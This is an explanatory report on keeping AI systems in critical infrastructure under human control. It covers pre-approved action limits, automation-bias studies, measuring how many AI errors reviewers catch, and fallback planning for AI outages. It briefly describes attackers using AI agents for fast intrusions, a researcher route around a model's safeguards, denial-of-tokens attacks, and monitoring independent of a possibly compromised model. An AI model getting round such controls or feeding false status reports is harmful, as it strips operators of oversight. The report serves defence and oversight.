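Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to approve them. A short circuit on a power line can damage equipment in less than a second, so protective relays, which detect such faults and open circuit breakers, have to act without waiting for approval. Defenders against cyber attacks face a similar problem. In one campaign, attackers using AI agents usually took about four hours to get from the first compromised account to deep access, but only 15 minutes in the fastest case, according to @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡*. A manager who needed an hour to decide whether to take a system offline could have acted in time in the typical case, but not in the fastest.

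The grid example shows that people cannot approve every action, but that is a weak reason to let AI decide. A conventional relay follows settings that engineers have calculated and tested, so they approve the rule in advance rather than each use. CISA and its partners also warn that AI systems may be too slow for the strict timing requirements of OT, and they give latency as one reason to limit AI control without a person in the loop. AI could still propose new relay settings for engineers to test before use.

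The case for AI is stronger in cyber defence, where attackers change their methods during an attack and fixed rules may not detect the next step. The UK government has accepted much of this argument. Its Cyber Shield plan, which SecurityWeek says the NCSC detailed on 7 July 2026, pairs AI agents that look for weaknesses with agents that defend systems in real time. The Record reports that the head of GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, said it would "hardwire" agentic AI into machine-speed defence.

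But the NCSC does not want operators to depend on such agents now. On 24 November it said that AI defence would eventually be the best answer but still needed to mature, and that basic security should come first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

Basic security can also give people more time to decide. The NCSC recommends limiting how many requests an account can make and using decoys to waste an attacking agent's time. Florian Roth of Nextron Systems argues in Help Net Security that organisations should remove every port, feature and outside connection that they cannot justify. Some of the AI-driven intrusions that @IT describes failed without a fast human decision, because the stolen account lacked a permission or security software blocked the next move.

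### Limits approved in advance

If an AI system has to act before anyone can approve each action, people can approve limits on its actions in advance. Suppose a utility lets AI adjust the water pressure in one district to save energy. Engineers allow it to choose any pressure from 3.5 to 4.5 bar and to change it by at most 0.1 bar every 10 minutes. A conventional controller rejects any command outside those limits, and a mechanical relief valve opens at 5 bar whatever the software does. An operator can switch the AI off at any time, which returns the district to a fixed 4 bar.

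The limit on speed gives an operator time to notice an unwanted rise in pressure and use the off switch, because the AI needs 50 minutes to go from 4 bar to the upper limit. Without the limit on speed, the AI could move the pressure between 3.5 and 4.5 bar every few seconds and damage pipes while staying within the approved range.

The AI must not be able to change the controller's limits, and the controller needs its own pressure gauge. If the controller and the AI shared a faulty gauge, the controller would accept commands based on a false reading. The utility should test the gauge, the valve and the off switch regularly, because a rare failure may be the first time anyone needs them.

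This arrangement is enough if every permitted setting is safe for as long as people might take to notice a problem, an independent instrument measures what matters for safety, and conventional control can take over at once. The pressure system meets these conditions if engineers have tested the whole permitted range.

A defensive AI system can sometimes be allowed to disconnect an office computer without a person's approval. With 500 office computers and one false alarm per 1,000 computer-days, it would wrongly disconnect one employee every two days, and the help desk could reconnect that person within minutes. At the same rate, it would wrongly disconnect one of 10 control-room computers about every 100 days. If each disconnection could leave operators unable to monitor the plant, a person should decide whether to disconnect those computers.

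People the organisation has named in advance can still make the slower containment decisions, as CISA advises. John Harmon of Elastic also wants every AI decision documented and traceable, MeriTalk reports. Documentation helps people review decisions afterwards, but it does not prevent a wrong disconnection.

Limits fail if they apply to the wrong quantity. At the utility that changed reservoirs, engineers might have allowed the AI to dose between 1 and 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre. If the new water used up chlorine faster, a dose within that range could still leave too little at the tap. The limit would have to apply to the chlorine level measured at the far end of the pipes, and staff would have to take over as soon as that level fell too low.

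Some actions have no safe range. Even a small release from a dam can endanger someone in the river below, and officers cannot take back a shot fired because of a false alert. A person should approve each of these actions. If there is no time to ask, the operator should use a conventional safety system that engineers can test thoroughly, or redesign the process so that the decision is less urgent.

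The hardest cases are those where waiting and acting are both dangerous. During an attack on a treatment plant, disconnecting the controllers may interrupt treatment, but leaving them connected may let the intruder change the chemical dose. No automatic default is safe unless a crew is ready to run the plant by hand. When a crew is ready, the person in charge can disconnect the controllers much sooner.

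## How well people catch an AI system's mistakes

A supervisor who has an independent reading, enough time and the authority to refuse can still approve a bad proposal. Psychologists who study automation bias distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice, as when a supervisor slows a healthy pump on the AI's recommendation without looking at the handheld vibration meter. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine also missed, as when a technician overlooks a failing bearing because no alarm sounded. An approval step offers no protection against errors of omission, because there is no proposal to review.

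### An experiment with simulated flights

Much of the research goes back to an experiment that Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, published with two colleagues in 1999. In the experiment, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, eighty students each made eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick and had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

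Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 3 per cent of them, according to Aviation Today (2000). The aided students also followed about 65 per cent of the wrong instructions. On average they thought the aid's instructions were right 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, so blind faith doesn't explain this.

Yet the aided students responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without the aid. The aid was usually right, and the benefit when it was right outweighed the harm when it was wrong. A utility that checks only whether its control room performs better overall with an AI tool could miss the same kind of harm.

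Skitka also tested whether people see the contrary evidence and dismiss it, or never look. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges pointed to the other. She told them how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would shut down. On average, they showed no preference for the computer and chose the more reliable source. This suggests that the students in the simulated flights had mostly failed to check the gauges, which is a good reason to display an independent reading right next to the AI's proposal. However, unlike a shift supervisor, these students had nothing else to do.

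Pilots made similar mistakes in a more realistic simulator. Aviation Today reports that nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, though the same pilots said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The group sizes come from a press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), by RSNA, the radiological society that published the study.

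| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The radiologists always had suggestions, so the gap between the columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline, wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below it, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

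AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a smaller study that measured the effects of missed cancers and false alarms separately. Ten readers examined mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. When the tool missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 per cent. When it raised a false alarm, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared rose from 21 to 39 per cent. Readers could examine and reject a spot the tool had marked, but no mark drew their attention to a cancer it had missed. The figures are rough because there were only ten readers, but they fit what Skitka found about unannounced events.

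LLMs can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three cases.

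Physicians in the group with planted errors scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That average includes three cases with good advice, so if the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70 per cent of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

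Wrong advice can also affect what doctors do next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents in a simulation were given an LLM's estimate of the risk that a breast finding was malignant. They chose the right next step in 84.0 per cent of assessments when the estimate was sound, and in 67.3 per cent when the researchers had made it wrong. Diagnostic accuracy fell sharply among junior residents but did not change much among advanced ones.

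### From clinics to control rooms

A utility cannot use these percentages directly in its own risk assessment. The researchers made the AI wrong in 30 per cent of the later mammograms and half of the ChatGPT cases, far more often than a useful product would be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammography figures directly to clinical practice, partly because the AI product was simulated.

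The tasks differ too. Most randomised studies of LLM diagnostic support have used written cases or structured tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. A control-room operator watches a process that keeps changing, can ask for another measurement and may see the effects of a mistake in time to correct it. The operator must also deal with alarms, phone calls and a long shift, which the physicians did not.

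Research on students and paid online volunteers may exaggerate the problem for trained staff, because people who have no stake in a task have little reason to check the advice they get. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares studies that looked for automation bias. In seven of them, experts did a task that matched their own work. Four of those found no automation bias, and the other three found much weaker evidence of it. But many of the radiologists and physicians in the experiments above followed bad advice while doing a familiar kind of work, so an operator should not assume that expertise will protect its staff.

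Skitka's gauge-watching task is closer to control-room work than any of the medical tests, even though her subjects were students. She found that people tend to miss problems that an automated aid fails to flag, and the ten mammography readers did the same with a real AI tool. This is probably the safest finding to apply to control rooms, and it adds to the case for keeping routine inspections.

### Does requiring a human check make matters worse?

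In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by an algorithm, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human oversight.

He argues that all three fail. An official who signs every recommendation unread satisfies the first. The second, discretion, helps only if people know when to overrule the algorithm, and most studies suggest that they tend to reject good advice and accept bad advice. The third, meaningful oversight, usually requires reviewers to understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information. But explanations can increase trust in wrong answers, and automation bias persists even after people are trained and told to check the algorithm's output.

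Green also argues that requiring human oversight does harm if the oversight doesn't work. The requirement lets an agency adopt an algorithm it would never trust to decide alone, and it shifts the blame for errors from the managers who chose the system to the staff who operate it. He cites a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. Green argues that if the court would not allow the score without a judge's oversight, it had little evidence for allowing it with that oversight. He wants agencies to show in writing that an algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using the algorithm.

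The best reply to Green is *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024). They consider the evidence mixed because operators have caught automated systems' errors in some studies. Green himself mentions child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues therefore ask what makes oversight work and name four conditions. The reviewer must have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be able to stay attentive and act on a decision, and want to reduce the risk.

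Software and people can also share the work in a way that uses people's strengths. The software produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with a guaranteed probability, rather than a single answer. If the set has only one member, the software decides, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, this has made the joint decisions more accurate.

The value of human review depends largely on what the organisation would do without it. If a utility would use an AI tool anyway, a reviewer who catches half of its errors is clearly an improvement. But if the utility puts an unreliable tool into service only because a supervisor will approve its output, every error the supervisor misses is a result of relying on that check, and Green's objection applies in full. His evidence also comes largely from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which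 nobody can verify at the time. His demand for proof still seems right for pumps, and easier to meet, because a technician can often go and measure one.

### Calculating how many errors get through

Three figures give the number of errors that pass review:

**errors that pass review = decisions × AI error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)**

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions, 2 per cent of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of the wrong ones. The system makes 200 errors (10,000 × 0.02), and reviewers miss 80 of them (200 × 0.4). Whether 80 missed errors are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does, so an operator should do the calculation separately for each type of decision.

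The formula leaves out the harm that reviewers do by rejecting correct proposals. If they wrongly reject 1 per cent of the 9,800 correct decisions, they add 98 errors. The total is then 178, not much lower than the 200 the AI would have made alone. Wrongly rejecting a proposal often does less harm than wrongly approving one, but not if the AI correctly proposed closing a valve to prevent a flood. The definition of effective oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from researchers in several disciplines, also accounts for the risks that human intervention introduces.

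As an AI system makes fewer errors, people may catch a smaller share of them. A reviewer who sees 100 decisions a day meets two errors a day at an error rate of 2 per cent, but only one every 100 working days at 0.01 per cent. After months in which every check has confirmed the AI's answer, another careful check hardly seems worth the effort. The reviewer also gets less practice at finding errors, and those that remain may be harder to spot because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first.

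| AI error rate | Errors in 10,000 decisions | Share caught | Errors that pass review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 200 | 60% | 80 |
| 1% | 100 | 20% | 80 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 20% | 40 |

In the second row, the AI makes half as many errors, but just as many get through because reviewers are less vigilant. This can't happen if the AI's error rate is below 0.8 per cent, because fewer than 80 errors would get through even if reviewers caught none. A much better AI system is therefore still safer overall. However, managers may still assume that reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors, and so expect 20 to get through when 40 do.

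The evidence for this decline is indirect, since the medical experiments did not vary the AI's error rate. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. Those with a more favourable attitude to AI corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions. A long run of good results could well encourage both attitudes.

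### What helps reviewers

Asking reviewers to reach their own judgement before they see the AI's is one of the better-supported safeguards. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that this reduces over-reliance. Some over-reliance remains, however. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25 per cent of a tissue sample, and then saw an AI estimate. Across 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. In 29 of those cases the change corrected a mistake, but in 38 it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Those 38 cases are about 7 per cent of all assessments. The share of wrong AI advice that the experts accepted must have been higher, since the 560 include cases where the AI was right.

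An engineer at a utility could write a short diagnosis of pump 14 from the raw readings before opening the AI's proposal, then look again if the two disagree. Doing the same for a few pumps that the AI has classified as healthy can also catch faults it missed. This method takes almost as long as doing the job without AI, so the utility would have to reserve it for serious decisions and a random sample of the rest.

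Many policies rely on explanations to help people catch an AI system's mistakes, but explanations have a poor record of doing so. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians saw an LLM's answer first and its reasoning afterwards. When the answer was biased, the reasoning did not undo its influence, although the estimates are very imprecise. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than solving the problem alone. For example, a technician can check in a minute whether a bearing's temperature has risen 12 degrees since noon, but a persuasive paragraph about how bearings wear gives the technician nothing to check.

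Confidence displays did better in a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical confidence rating from three LLMs of different families, with a red, amber or green light. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small.

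The physicians saw both displays together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The light also depends on the other models detecting the error, and they may detect planted mistakes more reliably than mistakes they would have made themselves. A green light on a wrong answer could make reviewers more careless. Before relying on such a display, an operator should check how often it shows green for wrong answers.

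In a second experiment by Skitka, 144 students flew alone or in pairs. Three common precautions did not measurably reduce either kind of error: adding a second person, printing "Verify" beside each instruction, and telling students in training that they must verify. Students whose training explained both kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the standard training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The second person also had arithmetic problems to solve, so the experiment suggests that a check by a busy colleague adds little, but a dedicated second reviewer might still help.

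Making people accountable has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

The case for rotation and workload limits rests more on reasoning than on trials. Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight will not be effective if watching a fleet of automated vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Shorter turns should help. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make experts give in to wrong advice more often, but when they did give in under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. Making corrections quicker may be an easier improvement, because participants in the experiment with 2,784 people corrected fewer errors when a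 correction took extra work. If a supervisor can approve a proposal with one click but has to fill in a form to refuse it, the utility should shorten the form.

Planting known errors among the AI system's real proposals might keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare and showing reviewers what they missed. None of these experiments tested this as a remedy, and reviewers could learn to recognise the planted errors. It is still worth doing because it also measures how many errors reviewers catch.

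### Measuring the detection rate

Even if an approval log shows that a reviewer spent three minutes on each decision, it does not prove that the reviewer found any errors. To estimate the share of errors caught, an organisation can test its reviewers as follows:

1. **Collect realistic errors.** Engineers take wrong proposals from past records and write others, including subtle ones. They agree on the correct answer to each in advance.
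2. **Mix them into normal work at a low rate.** Reviewers know that tests take place but not when. Software outside the AI system marks each test item and blocks it from taking effect, whatever the reviewer decides.
3. **Test omissions separately.** Staff replay a past shift on a simulator with one genuine warning removed, and see whether the operator notices the fault from the other instruments.
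4. **Count both kinds of mistake.** The detection rate is the number of planted errors caught divided by the number planted. The organisation also has independent experts check a sample of refusals to see how many correct proposals reviewers rejected.
5. **Tell reviewers what they missed.** Managers use the results to change the workload, the display or the AI's authority, and do not punish individuals, who would otherwise start refusing anything doubtful.

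Emergency services should run such tests only on recorded or simulated calls, because a false item in a live queue could delay help for a real caller.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors that reviewers catch. If they catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 74 per cent. In the example of 10,000 decisions, that range means reviewers would miss roughly 50 to 110 errors. If they catch 60 per cent of 200 planted errors, the range narrows to about 53 to 67 per cent. A small utility might need a year to test reviewers on that many, and until then it should assume the true rate is near the low end of its range.

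Planted errors may also be easier or harder to catch than real ones. To check the detection rate they give, experts who have not seen the AI's advice can review a random sample of approved decisions. In the same example, reviewers reject 120 genuine errors and approve 9,880 decisions, of which 80 are wrong. An audit of 500 approvals would find about four of those errors. Four in 500 implies about 80 missed errors in total, so the detection rate is 120 ÷ (120 + 80), again 60 per cent. But finding only four errors is compatible with a detection rate anywhere between about 37 and 85 per cent, so the organisation needs to audit a few thousand approvals or combine several years of results.

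The audit also supplies the other figure in the formula, the AI's error rate. An organisation that counts only the errors its reviewers reject would put that rate at 1.2 per cent, when the true rate is 2 per cent. If its reviewers became less attentive, they would reject fewer errors and the AI would appear more accurate.

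## Preparing to work without the AI system

If an audit shows that reviewers miss too many of an AI system's errors, the safest response may be to switch the system off. Managers will hesitate if nobody can do the work without it. Preparing to work without the system lets them switch it off, and also keeps the service going if the AI fails or someone else withdraws it.

### How an operator loses an AI system

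The loss of an AI system is obvious when a data centre fails and every request returns an error, but some losses are easy to miss. SecurityWeek describes what a security team might see when it runs out of tokens: requests that time out in the middle of an investigation, a platform that switches to a cheaper model without notice, or automated checks that stop running on minor alerts while the team assumes they still run.

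| Cause | What staff may see | Why it is hard to handle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outage of the provider, the network link or local power | Errors, or a screen that stops updating | Nobody knows whether it will last minutes or days |
| Cyberattack | Nothing at first, or false output | Staff may have to disconnect other systems too |
| Exhausted quota or budget | Slow, poor or missing answers | It tends to happen when demand is highest |
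| Model drift | Normal-looking output that is wrong | Nobody knows when the errors began |
| Provider withdraws or changes the model | An error, or new answers to old questions | The operator cannot reverse the decision |
| Loss of trust | No change in how the system runs | Staff must give up a tool that seems to work |

One plan can cover all six causes if it includes a way to detect silent failures. Drift, for example, produces no error message, so a plan triggered by one would never start.

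### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 the US company Anthropic released the LLM Claude Fable 5. Three days later the US government applied export controls that required the company to block foreign nationals from using it. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

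Users had no time to prepare. Willison (2026) published a log from a program that sent the model a greeting about once a minute that evening. The program received a normal reply just before 6:58 p.m. Pacific time and an error message a minute later.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and access returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic gave no date for restoring access to customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services, but promised to do so as quickly as possible.

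In its account, Anthropic mentions no infrastructure operator that depended on Fable 5, and the model had been available for only three days. The case is therefore good evidence of how suddenly a model can become unavailable and for how long, but we can learn little from it about the harm this could do to a public service. A contract would not have helped much, since neither the customer nor the vendor made the decision.

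The error message in Willison's log recommended an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, so users with undemanding tasks could switch within minutes. A utility could safely do the same only if it had already tested the older model on its own work. A backup model from the same company would also be unavailable if the company's entire service failed.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding. The company notifies users of each block and passes the request to Opus 4.8, so an engineer who had tested Fable 5 in June could get some answers from a different model in July. Anthropic also planned to remove Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions on 8 July, then postponed the change to 12 July after complaints, according to Android Authority's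 *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026).

### Running out of tokens

In October 2026 the cyber agencies of Canada, the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Managing AI Token Consumption for Operational Resilience*. The guidance advises infrastructure operators to identify critical functions that depend on AI and plan for reduced AI availability during outages, incidents and periods of high demand, according to *How to Manage SI Tokens* (Hale, 2026). ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies also want operators to keep manual fallbacks ready.

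The agencies rank uses of AI in three tiers. Cyber defence and incident response come first, followed by core business functions such as compliance and policy analysis. Routine tasks such as drafting emails come last, and an organisation can slow them down when demand peaks.

Suppose a utility buys 30 million tokens for a 30-day month. It normally uses 900,000 a day: 200,000 for cyber defence, 300,000 for core work and 400,000 for routine drafting. On the evening of day 20, with 12 million tokens left, it detects an attack, and its cyber defence tools begin using ten times as many tokens.

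| Response | Tokens used per day | Days until none are left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change nothing | 2.7 million | 4.4 |
| Stop routine drafting | 2.3 million | 5.2 |
| Stop core work too | 2.0 million | 6.0 |

Even if the utility stops all other use, it runs out of tokens four days before the month ends, because responding to the incident uses most of them. Besides sorting tasks into tiers, the utility needs another 8 million tokens in reserve, a contract that lets it buy more immediately, or analysts who can investigate without AI. ExecutiveGov notes that the agencies accept the extra cost of reserved capacity in return for continuity.

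Attackers can also lock out legitimate users through a denial-of-tokens attack, in which automated requests to an organisation's AI tools use up its tokens or trigger its rate limits. A denial-of-wallet attack runs up the bill, for example by making a model process its own output repeatedly. The agencies suggest sending records of token use to the software that collects security alerts, since an unusual spike in use may also mean that someone is stealing data.

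Heavy use can have a similar effect. Craig Hale (2026) reports in *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* that the US Army reinstated limits in July 2026 because troops used their allowances faster than expected. Civilian agencies may face tighter limits too. ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire* reports that Sterling Thomas, chief scientist of Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, expects federal use of AI to slow as introductory prices expire and agencies cap daily tokens. He also suggests open-weight models, which an organisation can run on its own equipment without a provider's quota.

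### Finding what depends on the AI

CISA and its partners want operators to list every AI component in the plant and everything that relies on one. The dependencies are usually harder to list. A maintenance planner may build next month's schedule from a spreadsheet without knowing that somebody fills it in from the AI's forecasts. Asking each team what it couldn't do tomorrow without the AI can reveal such links.

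An AI model on a server inside the plant may still need the office network to check passwords, set its clock or confirm its software licence. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), written with foreign partners, lists shared passwords, clocks, storage and backup services among the links that can stop a plant from running on its own. It advises operators to record who owns each connection, what passes through it and how quickly they would need it restored.

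For each use, the operator then sets the longest tolerable interruption, meaning the time from losing the AI's help to unacceptable harm. The water utility might decide on these limits:

| Use of AI | Longest interruption | What takes over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjusting water pressure in a district | A few seconds | A conventional controller holds 4 bar |
| Estimating chlorine at the far end of the pipes | 12 hours | Staff test tap water and set the dose |
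| Drafting work orders | 2 days | A planner writes them |
| Predicting bearing failures | 2 weeks | Technicians check each pump with a handheld meter |

The table covers how soon the replacement must start, and the utility also has to know how long the replacement can continue. A planner can write work orders by hand for a weekend, but doing so for three months might require hiring someone.

### Deciding when to switch it off

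CISA and its partners leave each operator to set the thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. A statistical check on the model's own predictions would have missed the drift in the chlorine estimates, because the estimates stayed at a normal level. To detect this kind of drift, the utility has to compare the estimates with something the model doesn't influence, such as tap samples.

Suppose staff take a sample every four hours, and the limit is a difference of 0.2 milligrams per litre between the sample and the model's estimate. Even when the model is working well, chance errors exceed the limit in 2 per cent of samples. If the utility switched off the model after one such sample, it would do so needlessly about every eight days. If it waited for two in a row, and the chance errors were independent, it would do so needlessly about once every 14 months.

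A fault that begins just after a sample could go unnoticed for almost four hours, and waiting for a second sample to confirm it takes another four. If the supervisor then needs one hour to decide and the crew needs two to start manual testing, the total is 11 hours, just within the 12-hour limit. With samples every six hours, the total would be 15 hours. The utility should act at once on any sample below the safe minimum, whatever the model estimates.

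The operator can suspend the model's recommendations without taking a measurement whenever the plant changes its water source, the vendor updates the software or the output stops arriving on time. Engineers then check the model before staff rely on it again.

The plan should name the person who can switch the AI off, and the shift supervisor is the obvious choice. A supervisor who needs a manager's permission at 3 a.m. will probably wait until morning. Switching the AI back on is less urgent, so the utility can reserve that decision for an engineer who has seen the test results. Software outside the AI should monitor it, since a faulty or compromised model's own status reports could be wrong.

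### From automation to manual work

When the AI stops, the operator should normally fall back first to conventional automation. A simple controller that adds chlorine in proportion to the flow is less precise than a good model, but engineers can predict what it will do. The controller also gives the crew time to arrive. CISA and its partners want operators to cover AI failures, and how to bypass or replace the AI, in the plant's existing safety and incident procedures, so staff don't have to look for a separate plan during an emergency.

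If an attack has also made the conventional controls untrustworthy, people have to run the equipment themselves. Suppose the utility has 12 normally unattended sites, and during manual operation someone must visit each one every four hours. Each visit takes 40 minutes, including travel.

- Each site needs 24 ÷ 4 = 6 visits a day, so 12 sites need 72.
- At 40 minutes each, the visits take 72 × 40 ÷ 60 = 48 staff-hours a day.
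- If a person does 6 productive hours in an eight-hour shift, the work fills 48 ÷ 6 = 8 shifts a day.

If the utility needs eight people a day, each working one shift, it has 56 shifts to fill a week. At five shifts per person, that takes 12 trained people before allowing for sickness and leave, or about twice as many if safety rules require people to work in pairs. With three fixed shifts a day, the utility couldn't divide eight people evenly, so it would have to schedule three on each shift, or nine a day.

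A utility with only four trained people can fill 20 shifts a week, or about 17 staff-hours a day. It could visit every site roughly every 11 hours, or keep the four-hour schedule at four sites and stop visiting the other eight. Managers should choose between these options in advance. They could also train more people, borrow staff from a neighbouring utility under an agreement, or fit basic alarms that allow fewer visits.

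### Whether people still know how

The calculation assumes that trained staff can still do the job. CISA and its partners give no figures for how quickly reliance on AI erodes manual skills. The experiments on automation bias tested whether people followed bad advice, not whether they became worse at working without advice.

Organizations can collect their own evidence. Before introducing an AI dosing tool, the utility could record how long each operator takes to test a sample, calculate a dose and set a pump by hand, and how many mistakes they make. It would then repeat the exercise every six months with different readings of similar difficulty.

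If the average time rose from 25 to 40 minutes in a year, the cause might be the AI, but it might also be that experienced operators had retired. Following the same operators would remove the effect of staff changes. Comparing them with operators at a site without the tool would help separate the AI's effect from that of other changes, such as a new type of pump. With eight operators at each site, only a large difference would be convincing. Even if the cause remained unclear, the utility would learn whether its crew could do the work within the time limit, which it needs to know in any case.

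Regular manual shifts should help to preserve skills because operators practise on real equipment, and these shifts are probably easier to justify than extra classroom training. The plant loses the AI's benefit during manual shifts, but one a month per operator gives up little. The shifts need to include unusual conditions, because an operator who practises only on calm afternoons may still struggle during a storm.

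### Isolation for weeks or months

On 5 May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify to advise infrastructure operators on keeping essential services running through a geopolitical crisis. CISA tells operators to assume attackers already have some access to their operational technology and that telecommunications, the internet and vendors are unavailable. The aim is "safe operations for weeks to months while isolated", as quoted in the trade magazine POWER. Operators decide which customers have priority, such as military sites and lifeline services, and how much power or water those customers need. The American Hospital Association passed the advice on to hospitals (AHA, 2026).

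Australia had started a programme with the same name seven months earlier. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) sets a firmer target of three months in isolation. One of its examples of what can go wrong is the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the United States. The attackers breached the company's office systems, but the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and the US East Coast had fuel shortages for a week. A company that can run its pipeline without the office network has less reason to shut it down.

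The 2026 edition of *CI Fortify* shows how a fictional electricity company could isolate itself in five steps:

1. Stop remote workers from reaching the OT.
2. Stop staff on the premises from reaching it remotely.
3. Cut all connections between the OT and other systems.
4. Cut less important connections to other companies' OT.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The company decides in advance what will trigger each step. A cloud AI tool that relies on plant data would stop receiving it by the third step at the latest. The company would lose the tool's help by disconnecting during an attack, when staff were busiest. It has to bring in extra people before cutting the connection, or accept that some work will stop.

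Outside help and supplies may also be scarce. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners expect operators to compete for the same vendors, incident responders, fuel and chemicals in a crisis. They advise operators to remove outside dependencies that would hinder isolation and to confirm what priority their contracts give them. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA wants equipment vendors to remove barriers to isolation and recovery. For a vendor of AI tools, that could mean offering a licence that still works after three months offline.

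Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* quotes Duncan Greatwood, head of the security firm Xage Security, as objecting that isolation is not enough by itself because intruders often get in long before a crisis. He has a commercial interest, since his company sells controls for use inside the network, but the Australian guidance makes the same point and therefore also recommends that operators prove they can rebuild their systems. Operators with many scattered sites may be unable to isolate themselves fully because they still need a telephone company's lines. For them, the directorate and its partners recommend strong encryption and a plan for losing those lines.

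### Backups that work offline

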